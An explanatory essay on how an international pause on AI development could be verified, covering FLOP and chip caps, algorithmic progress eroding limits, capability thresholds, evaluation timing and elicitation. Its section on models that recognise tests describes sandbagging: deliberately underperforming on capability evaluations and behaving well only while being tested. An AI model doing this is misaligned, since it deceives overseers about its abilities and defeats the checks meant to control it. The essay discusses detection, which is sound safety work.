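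The EU AI Act uses parameter counts to help classify models, not to forbid them. The parameter count is one of the criteria the European Commission considers when it decides whether a model below the computation threshold should face the stricter duties. A recital also suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, counts as general-purpose. Parameter counts are useful as supporting evidence, but a pause that limited only parameters would leave too much training legal.

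### Sixteen chips and two years

A hardware cap limits what an owner could do with a set of chips. If a cluster is too slow to complete a forbidden training run in a reasonable time, inspectors don't have to know what it is computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends using this to reduce the work of verification. Inspectors would first exclude as much hardware as they could for being unable to support a large run, then check how people use the rest.

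The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts the line at 16 H100-equivalents. Anyone may keep that many chips unmonitored, but larger clusters have to be in facilities declared to the treaty's technical body. The drafters chose the number to fit their limits on training. They assume the 8-bit format FP8, in which an H100 runs at twice its 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, and 50% utilization:

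16 × 2 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that speed, the cluster takes about 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, and about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and crossing the higher one is impractically slow.

The cap's weakness is that it delays a large run without preventing it. A two-year delay is long in a commercial race but short compared with the halt Scher and colleagues want, which could last decades. Over ten years, one unmonitored cluster could perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit for a single run. The drafters expect that the cap may have to come down, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents, which would double the delay to four years.

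A speed limit also does not settle how to rate the owner's chips. Under the draft treaty's adjustment for number format, an H100 gets the same rating in FP8 as in FP16. The treaty also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s, and this limit can matter more than the speed limit. Nvidia's later H200 is no faster than the H100 by its specifications but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so only nine would fit under the memory limit.

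Al Ramiah and colleagues are wary of using anything except FLOP or FLOP/s as the main trigger for a pause. They accept that the speed of memory and of the links between chips affects how much training a cluster can do, but consider these measures too complex and variable for a clear rule. This objection is weaker against Scher and colleagues' memory limit, because a chip's data sheet lists its memory capacity in gigabytes. It applies more to the links between chips, which the treaty also has to cover.

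### What counts as one cluster

Without a rule about connections, an owner could comply by calling one cluster two. The draft treaty counts chips together if they meet any of three tests:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres.
- They are networked to work on the same task.

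Inspectors can check the first two tests by counting chips and examining cables. The third covers chips in different buildings that work together over slow connections, and inspectors need evidence of what the chips are doing to apply it. The treaty needs this test because researchers are getting better at training over slow connections. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this trend to make any hardware limit harder to maintain. But the test brings back some of the monitoring that a hardware cap was supposed to avoid.

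*Keep the Future Human* describes a technical alternative in which each chip would carry a built-in list of the other chips it may connect to. A chip couldn't join a larger cluster even if its owner bought more hardware. The verifier would then have to trust the lists and make sure nobody could alter them, rather than inspect cables.

The cap applies to capacity, so chips count toward it whether or not they are in use. Under the draft treaty, broken and surplus chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. Governments would also have to register the type, number and location of the chips in every large cluster, along with the connections between them, and update the register at least every 90 days.

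### The higher limits

Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Miotti and colleagues would prohibit anything above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and require licences from 10¹⁷. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* gives 10²⁰ and 10¹⁸. The table converts these limits into numbers of H100s at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, their speed in a 16-bit format. The training times are for FP8 at 50% utilization. FP8 doubles the speed and 50% utilization halves it, so each H100 still performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

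| Limit | Equivalent in H100s | What applies above it | Time to train to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to train to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 16 | Declared site with monitoring | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Miotti and colleagues, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | Licence | 116 days | 320 years |
| Aguirre, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | Reporting and extra checks on the hardware | 12 days | 32 years |
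| Miotti and colleagues, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | Prohibition | 28 hours | 3 years |
| Aguirre, 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | Prohibition, for inference | Not limited | Not limited |

If the 10¹⁹ limit applies to a single cluster, it complements Miotti and colleagues' cap on training much as the 16-chip limit complements Scher and colleagues'. A cluster at the limit would take about three years to reach the prohibited 10²⁷ FLOP. The limit is also close to the size at which outsiders can still find most sites. But it would make a poor pause by itself, because the same cluster could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in four months.

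Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s restricts how fast a finished AI system may produce outputs. This makes it a different kind of limit from Miotti and colleagues' figure, although Koopmanschap and Barten list both in the same row. Aguirre defines the rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the last one. He wants to stop AI from operating too quickly for people to control, and he relies on a separate cap of 10²⁷ FLOP to limit training.

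A verifier enforcing the inference limit would have to decide which computations belong to one system. Aguirre counts connected neural networks and the software around them as one system. A thousand copies of a model would presumably be one system if they worked together on a research problem, and separate systems if they answered unrelated customers. The chips could be identical in both cases, so the verifier couldn't tell which case applied by counting them.

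Aguirre's lower figure of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s does apply to hardware, among other things. Chips in a fast-connected cluster of that size would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running, and the governor would also receive data about their use. Aguirre equates 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. But a B200 is only a little more than twice as fast as an H100 in the same 16-bit number format, so the tenfold difference presumably comes from rating the B200 in a less precise format. A treaty that states its limit in FLOP/s has to specify the format, or one interpretation of the limit could allow several times as many chips as another.

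### The cost to lawful users

A cap on computing capacity affects everyone who owns enough chips, including people who have never trained a model. Scher and colleagues give three eight-chip H100 servers in one building as an example of a cluster that would need monitoring. Those servers might belong to three unrelated university laboratories, or they might be running an existing model for a hospital, which the treaty allows.

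The owners might still be able to use their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, under monitoring. Smaller clusters might have to move into a monitored facility, with the owner working remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. The move would be harder on an owner who keeps machines on site to protect confidential data.

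The drafters expect few individuals to be affected, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests a stricter limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person. It acknowledges that this would hamper some people's work, but argues that losing a few interesting projects is better than setting the limit too high and risking everyone's death. The strength of this argument depends on how likely a handful of chips is to produce anything dangerous. At the speed assumed in the treaty, 16 H100s would take about a thousand years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to produce the example checkpoint in the previous section.

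Lower limits also start to affect consumer hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming chips have the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 50 of them would exceed the 16-chip limit. The draft treaty covers hardware that people could repurpose for AI, so a literal reading would include a gaming café or animation studio with 50 of these chips in one building. A verifier would also have to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling a similar collection.

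Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that rules on AI chips would leave phones and laptops alone, because an H100 costs about $40,000, and that delays and memory limits make many small chips much less useful together than their raw speed would indicate. That is a good reason to doubt that gaming chips are dangerous, but a rule that adds up raw speed would still cover them. The drafters would need to exempt consumer hardware explicitly and find a way to keep the exemption from becoming a loophole.

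The LessWrong essay *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* accepts some export controls and identity checks on customers, but argues that more severe controls on chips carry greater risks, which governments must weigh against the danger they are trying to prevent. By that standard, a limit of 10,000 chips is much easier to defend than a limit of 16, because it affects far fewer owners.

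### Limits on new data centres

Governments can also limit hardware through its electricity supply. On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a halt of up to a year to state environmental reviews for new data centres that need 50 megawatts or more, according to Forkast. A 50-megawatt site can run roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents, at about one kilowatt each. Officials can check a planned site's power needs from its permit application, long before any chips arrive. But more efficient chips will fit more computing into the same 50 megawatts, and the order doesn't restrict what existing sites do.

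Leahy and Alfour want a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, but in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* they oppose a US ban on new data centres. This is partly because they expect companies to build abroad, or to invest in better algorithms and train more capable models on the chips they already have.

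## How better training methods weaken a fixed limit

A cap on FLOP stays fixed, but developers learn to do more with the same computation by finding better model designs, training text and ways of adjusting parameters. A run that complies with the cap in the third year of a pause could therefore produce the sort of model the drafters wanted to prevent.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of training computation multiplied by the improvement in methods since a reference date. If a new method halves the FLOP needed for a given level of performance, 10²⁴ FLOP of training with it counts as 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a cap of C FLOP allows the following after T years:

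E = C × gᵀ

E is the number of FLOP a developer would have needed at the start of the pause to get the same result. The authority would have to lower the cap to C ÷ gᵀ to hold capability constant.

The usual historical figure for g comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for prediction error, L. Leaving out a constant, it is:

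L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

N_eff and D_eff are the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, each multiplied by an efficiency factor that grows exponentially over time. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Since training computation is about 6ND, the gain in effective compute is the product of the two efficiency factors. If each factor doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

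Ho and colleagues estimated a median doubling time of 8.4 months for the total, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Rounding to eight months makes g about 2.8 and gives a factor of about 23 over three years. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow the capability that required 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, and the authority would have to lower the cap to about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP to hold capability constant. The three-year factor is about 260 with the shortest doubling time in the confidence interval and about 6 with the longest.

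The lower cap is much harder to enforce. A secret 100-day run needs about 290 H100s to reach the original cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 13 to reach the lower cap of 4.4 × 10²². Scher and colleagues point out that the size of cluster needing monitoring shrinks as fast as training methods improve. The largest cluster their draft treaty leaves unmonitored would take two years to reach the original cap, but only about 32 days to reach the lower one. To restore the two-year delay, the treaty would have to limit unmonitored clusters to less than one chip.

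A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP leaves more room to lower it. After three years of reductions at the same rate, it would be 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still just high enough to police mainly by looking for large sites.

Some writers use "effective compute" more broadly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better methods, and rounds the result down to 10. Only better methods weaken a FLOP cap, since the cap already limits how much computation a developer can use in a run.

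### Newer and higher estimates

The 2024 study covers only pretraining and stops in 2023, so it misses the later gains from reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, the study's lead author, Anson Ho, gave a best guess for all training combined of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He acknowledged that the evidence is poor. The pretraining estimates he collected range from about 1.1 to 300 when their error bars are included, partly because companies often don't disclose training computation and benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

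Post-training is the least well measured part. One estimate in Ho's table is that individual post-training inventions are usually worth 5 to 30 times as much training computation. Another is that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about tenfold on some tests. Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer, so part of the computation has moved to inference, which a training cap doesn't cover.

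Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the draft treaty, took a simpler approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He looked at how models from 2023 to 2025 scored on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the least computation any developer had used to reach it and measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and his weighted average was nearly 60-fold. After allowing for other evidence, his final estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

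The method is sensitive to a few unusual models, and the yearly factor for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000. One reader objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and to use more computation per answer. But the same reader forecast that the computation needed for one high score would fall from 3.8 × 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP within a year, also much faster than the 2024 estimate.

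Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly other developers become able to match an existing model with less computation. Much of this may come from distillation, which can help a developer match existing models but, as Ho notes, doesn't make more capable models possible with the largest amount of computation already in use. A catch-up rate of 20 is therefore relevant to a cap like 10²⁴, which is meant to stop developers from training new models as good as today's best. That rate is probably too high for a cap meant only to keep anyone from surpassing those models.

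Prices are a worse guide, because the price of using a model also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Scher quotes an OpenAI estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 40-fold a year. He also cites a study of prices in which Hans Gundlach and co-authors found declines of 5 to 10 times a year. When they compared only open models and removed the fall in hardware prices, the decline was about 3 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also finds that the hardware-adjusted rate is close to the rate for pretraining. If drafters used 40 as g, they would cut a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.6 × 10¹⁹ after three years, less than a two-thousandth of the level that the 2024 estimate supports.

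### Why a cap may slow its own erosion

A cap on computation may also slow the improvement in methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much computation each one saved. Even after they added estimates from other research, the total saving at small scale was under 100-fold.

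Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach one level of prediction error, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower level. When they extended the trend to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between parameters and training text.

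On this account, much of the measured progress came from using two inventions at ever larger scales. A cap stops that growth, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that regulatory limits on computation could substantially slow progress in methods.

Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), also found slow progress at a fixed scale. He analysed a public contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a set prediction error as quickly as possible on eight H100s. He combined the contest's records with earlier data on the same kind of model and estimated a gain of about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or 2.2-fold including improvements in training data.

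These are the strongest reasons to expect a fixed limit to weaken slowly, but they don't justify planning for that. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also don't test post-training or data improvements. Ho notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

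A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is also about 77 times the 2023 budget in the study, so developers could still discover and use methods that only work well at fairly large scales. One such discovery could use up years of safety margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold for 2017 training budgets, which would be about four years of progress.

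| Yearly gain, g | Basis | What a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years | Cap that would hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach, small models with fixed data | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| 2.8 | Ho and colleagues, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 × 10²² |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ |
| 20 | Scher, catch-up | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

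### If AI speeds up the research

All these estimates describe research done mostly by people. Existing models can also do research through inference, which most definitions of a pause allow. There are early signs of a speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that, among people contributing to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the share of working days on which they added code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later.

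Better training methods could produce AI systems that are better at research, which then find still better methods. This loop accelerates only if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, and published estimates differ on whether it does. Ho leans against a runaway acceleration, because new methods often need testing at large scale and computation for those tests is limited. A cap would tighten that limit by forbidding the largest tests. Even so, he gives roughly a 15% chance that fully automated research would bring a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a single year. After such a gain, a training run capped at 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what required 10²⁹ FLOP a year earlier.

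### Ways to adjust the limit

The simplest protection is to set the cap low at the start. Scher and colleagues set theirs at about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. But if training methods become 2.8 times more efficient each year, a developer could train a model as capable as R1 within that cap after only 16 months. If they become 10 times more efficient each year, it would take about seven months.

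A treaty could instead lower the cap on a fixed schedule, which gives developers notice and the verifier a number to enforce on any date. The schedule also has to say whether a run must meet the cap in force when it starts or when it ends, since a long run could be legal when it starts but over the cap by the time it ends. But the drafters have to guess future values of g. Suppose the schedule assumes that g is 2.8 and it is actually 10. After three years, the lowered cap would allow 44 times as much effective compute as the drafters intended. If g is actually 1.6, the cap would allow less than a fifth of the intended amount and shut down harmless work.

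No schedule for lowering the cap can continue for long, because the cap eventually reaches amounts of computation that almost anyone can perform. In the 8-bit format and at the 50% utilization that the draft treaty assumes, one H100 performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. If g is 2.8, then after about 40 months that amount could train a model as capable as 10²⁴ FLOP can today, provided the model fits in the chip's memory. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects limits based on computation to become unworkable if a single consumer chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. This is the main argument for also restricting research that improves training methods.

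An expert body could adjust the limit in response to actual improvements in training methods. Under the draft treaty, the director-general of the technical body can change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either of the council's initial members, the United States and China, can veto it. A government whose companies had found the better method would have a reason to veto a lower threshold, and a developer could wait a month to see whether the old limit returned. Every laboratory would also learn from an emergency cut that somebody had found a much better method.

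The body would also need an agreed baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary transformers. A rule that lowers the cap "in line with progress" should therefore name the methods to compare against, such as the best ones known when the pause began.

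Another approach is to freeze training methods. The draft treaty requires training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list, which covers model designs, training procedures and ways of selecting or generating data. Inspectors check the code before the run starts and treat an unlisted technique as evidence of forbidden research. They would need enough expertise to recognise a new method in unfamiliar code and decide when a modified old one counts as new. Runs below 10²² FLOP don't have to follow the list, so this threshold would have to fall along with the main cap.

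Data is probably the hardest part of training to cover with a list of approved techniques. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues from experience that a large share of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. Gundlach is less convinced, and attributes more of the gain to how developers use their data. If Beren is right, a developer could use only approved techniques and still improve its models considerably by preparing better text. Inspectors would have to compare the quality of enormous datasets, because approving the filtering code wouldn't show whether the data had improved.

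The authority could also test models trained within the cap. Under the draft treaty, the technical body may evaluate any model from a declared run to decide whether its limits need revision. The authority could measure progress more directly by training a reference model at the cap with the methods known when the pause began, then finding how little computation current methods need to match it. If they need 4.4 × 10²² FLOP instead of 10²⁴, the authority would have both an estimate of progress and a new cap. This test would not require training a model above the cap.

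This test measures current methods only at the smaller scale, so it will underestimate their advantage at the cap if that advantage grows with computation. The authority would therefore also have to train a model with them at the full cap and examine the result. That would cost about a million dollars at 10²⁴ FLOP, at Scher and colleagues' 2025 prices, and about a thousand times as much at 10²⁷. At the higher cap, this run might itself produce a dangerous model.

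### Methods that developers keep secret

All of these remedies except the initial margin and the fixed schedule require the authority to know how good the best methods are, but companies keep those methods secret. Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, because he had no good estimate of its training computation. The few figures from inside the companies are informal. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Ho cites an estimate of threefold from Anthropic's safety policy, which gives no reasoning for the figure.

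Inspectors under the draft treaty would have much better data than today's researchers, because they could access the records of every declared run above 10²² FLOP. They could calculate the rate of progress among declared runs fairly well.

But a developer with an unusually good method would have a reason to keep it out of those runs. Revealing it could lead the authority to lower the cap for everyone, including that developer. The developer might prefer to save the method for the end of the pause or for a secret run. With a tenfold improvement, it could match a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 100 days using about 29 hidden H100s instead of 290. Inspectors who didn't know about the method would be looking for clusters ten times too large.

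Inspection also risks spreading the methods it uncovers. The draft treaty forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility, but an inspector from a rival country could still remember a method and share it. The authority could reduce this risk by having a small permanent staff review the most sensitive code, though both governments would then have to trust that staff's judgement about what counts as new. Barnett classes continued progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse, so a leak could mean that the cap has to be permanently lower.

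## Forbidding models above a dangerous capability level

A capability limit forbids developers from creating a model that can do a specified dangerous thing, however they train it. Better training methods don't weaken the limit, because it applies to the finished model rather than the computation used to train it. Training runs of any size are legal if the resulting model stays below the limit. But an inspector can't determine a model's abilities from its design or from chip logs, so somebody has to test the model, and the result depends on how well they test it.

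### Existing wordings

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". It launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and more than 71,000 people have signed it. The statement doesn't define superintelligence, but an introductory paragraph describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Nobody could test a model on essentially all tasks. A model that beat everyone at hacking and weapons design but not at writing poetry might also fall outside the description.

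Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI whose thinking is so far beyond human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition covers the lopsided model, but no inspector can directly test whether a model could destroy humanity. Inspectors would have to test component skills, such as hacking and long-term planning, and judge what a model could do with them together.

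AI companies have set lower and more specific thresholds in their safety policies, mostly to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's policy, last revised in May 2026, has a threshold for automated AI research that the company can meet in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the speedup and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training, and the company says only that it remains free to pause when it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026).

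The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closer to a pause, because OpenAI would halt further development at the "Critical" level for self-improvement until it had specified adequate safeguards. That level includes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. All three companies also have thresholds for help with biological or chemical weapons.

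### The California lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to impose a capability limit on five companies. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), an Associated Press report, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems or prevent them from causing harm.

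According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the injunction would bar each company from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than its best system on the day of filing. A separate request would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

This limit is easier to test than a ban on superintelligence, because the reference system already exists. A verifier could give the old and new systems the same tasks and compare the results. The court would still have to decide whether unreleased systems count when identifying a company's best, and how to treat a new system that is better at programming but worse at translation. It would also set five different limits, one for each company, so the company that was ahead on 12 November could keep its lead while the injunction lasted.

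The word "system" may also extend the injunction beyond training. Giving an existing model better search tools or instructions can make the system more capable without changing the model's parameters, so the injunction, read literally, could forbid some ordinary software updates.

### Choosing the capability and the test

The drafters of a treaty forbidding any model that can do AI research without human help would first have to define that ability precisely, which is difficult. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic later clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. The two differ greatly if researchers work twice as fast but have no more chips to run their experiments.

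The definition should also tie the capability to a particular model. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that the model had not met the research threshold. A day later, the company declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But if a pause had prohibited crossing that threshold, a verifier could not have identified which model was forbidden.

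Next, the drafters need a test. They might assemble 100 research tasks that would each take an expert a week, and forbid any model that completes at least half. A model whose true success rate is 50% will not score exactly 50 every time. The standard error is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05

That is 5 percentage points, so about 95% of such models' scores would fall between 40 and 60. A developer whose model scored 45 could not show that it was really below the limit. With 400 tasks the range would narrow to between 45 and 55.

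Adding more tasks doesn't help if they measure the wrong abilities. A model might complete well-specified assignments and still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running, or the reverse. The tasks also have to stay secret, because under a capability limit developers would want low scores instead of the usual high ones, and could train a model to fail tasks they recognised.

### When to test

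Testing a model only after training is too late, because a forbidden model would already exist and someone could copy or steal it. The treaty could instead require tests of checkpoints during training.

Each doubling of computation tends to improve a model by a broadly similar amount, so testers might examine the model at 1%, 2%, 4% and so on, up to 64% of the planned FLOP. In a 100-day run at constant speed, they would do the last test on day 64 and then none for 36 days. The schedule therefore also needs a maximum number of days between tests.

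Tests of checkpoints taken during pretraining also understate what the finished model will be able to do. Engineers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of pretraining, which improves the model, and post-training improves it further. To find out what a checkpoint could become, testers would have to put a copy through short versions of both the final part of pretraining and post-training. This is also training, so a pause would have to exempt it. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body grant exemptions for safety evaluations.

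Careful tests take time. Leaving 100,000 H100s idle for two weeks while waiting for results would cost about $67 million at $2 per chip-hour, although the developer could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime. If training continued, another 14% of a 100-day run would be complete when the results arrived. Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in 2024, when it finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were still improving them. It then extended the maximum interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

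### Getting the model's best performance

Testers have to find out what a model can do when somebody tries hard to make it succeed. This is called elicitation. They might let the model reason through a problem before answering, give it software tools, undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, or fine-tune it on similar tasks.

Even the number of attempts can change the result. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is:

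1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 40% in 10 attempts and 92% in 50. Someone who can check answers easily, for example by running a program to see if it works, can use the one success and ignore the failures. The 5% score therefore greatly understates the model's capability for that user.

Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as repeated attempts and step-by-step reasoning. It considered the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities low. But such techniques can have a large effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computation.

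Poor elicitation can only make testers underestimate what a model can do. They know a model can do a task once it has done it, but a failure shows only that their methods didn't get it to succeed. Somebody may find a better method a year later and show that a model everyone had considered legal had been over the limit. By then the developer may have released it openly, so the treaty would have to specify whether the limit applies to what a model can do or to what testers had shown when they approved it.

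### Who decides

Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can depend on who judges it, as Anthropic's research threshold shows. The company's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration in AI progress below the threshold of a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

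The disagreement mattered little because the company could continue training either way. Under a prohibition, the 1.5% gap between 1.97 and 2 could determine whether a company had to abandon a model worth billions of dollars. The company could hardly be left to decide that itself, especially since Anthropic had admitted in February that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

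An outside judge has to be able to explain its decision as well as make it. METR had extensive access to non-public data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. The precaution is sensible, and perhaps even a safety measure, but a rival government asked to continue its own pause would have to accept METR's conclusion largely on trust.

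### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is being tested could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limitations of its analysis: models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and they may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

A model that recognizes a capability test can score below its ability, but not above it, because it can't solve problems that are beyond it. Alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave, are more vulnerable in this respect because a model can behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Testers can look for signs of underperformance on capability tests, such as a model failing easy tasks while solving harder ones, or doing better in everyday use than in tests. They can also fine-tune the model with rewards for correct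 answers and see if its score jumps. Even if they find no such signs, they can't be sure the model showed its full ability.

### Why the draft treaty limits FLOP instead

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they chose to limit FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. Developers can forecast its average error in predicting text much better. That error could stand in for capability, but it is only loosely related to it. Anthropic's risk report lists the possibility that relevant capabilities will change suddenly as models grow.

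Scher and colleagues also argue for stopping training early because they expect controls on inference to be more invasive than controls on training. Governments have to control both once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe when somebody runs it. Scher and colleagues make the same argument about models that can automate AI research.

They also cite arms control treaties, which often use numerical limits to prevent disputes over the meaning of words. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Geologists and seismologists could still dispute an explosion's size, but the governments didn't have to agree on which warheads were too dangerous.

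### Presuming that a large run aims at superintelligence

Besides setting FLOP limits, the draft treaty forbids governments to develop superintelligence "by any means" in its first article. To make this ban enforceable, Scher and colleagues add a presumption to the definition of superintelligence. If AI development exceeds the treaty's training limits without the technical body's explicit authorization, everyone must assume that it aims to create superintelligence.

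If a company secretly uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit, to train what it describes as a translation model, inspectors only have to show that the run was over the limit and that nobody had authorized it. They don't have to prove what the model can do or what the company intended. Some countries' drug laws similarly presume that anyone carrying more than a certain weight of a drug intends to sell it.

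Under the EU AI Act, a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computation suggests. The treaty's presumption allows no such defence, so a company cannot avoid the treaty's limits by calling a run harmless before anyone has tested the result. But even a genuine translation project then counts as an attempt to build something that could destroy humanity.

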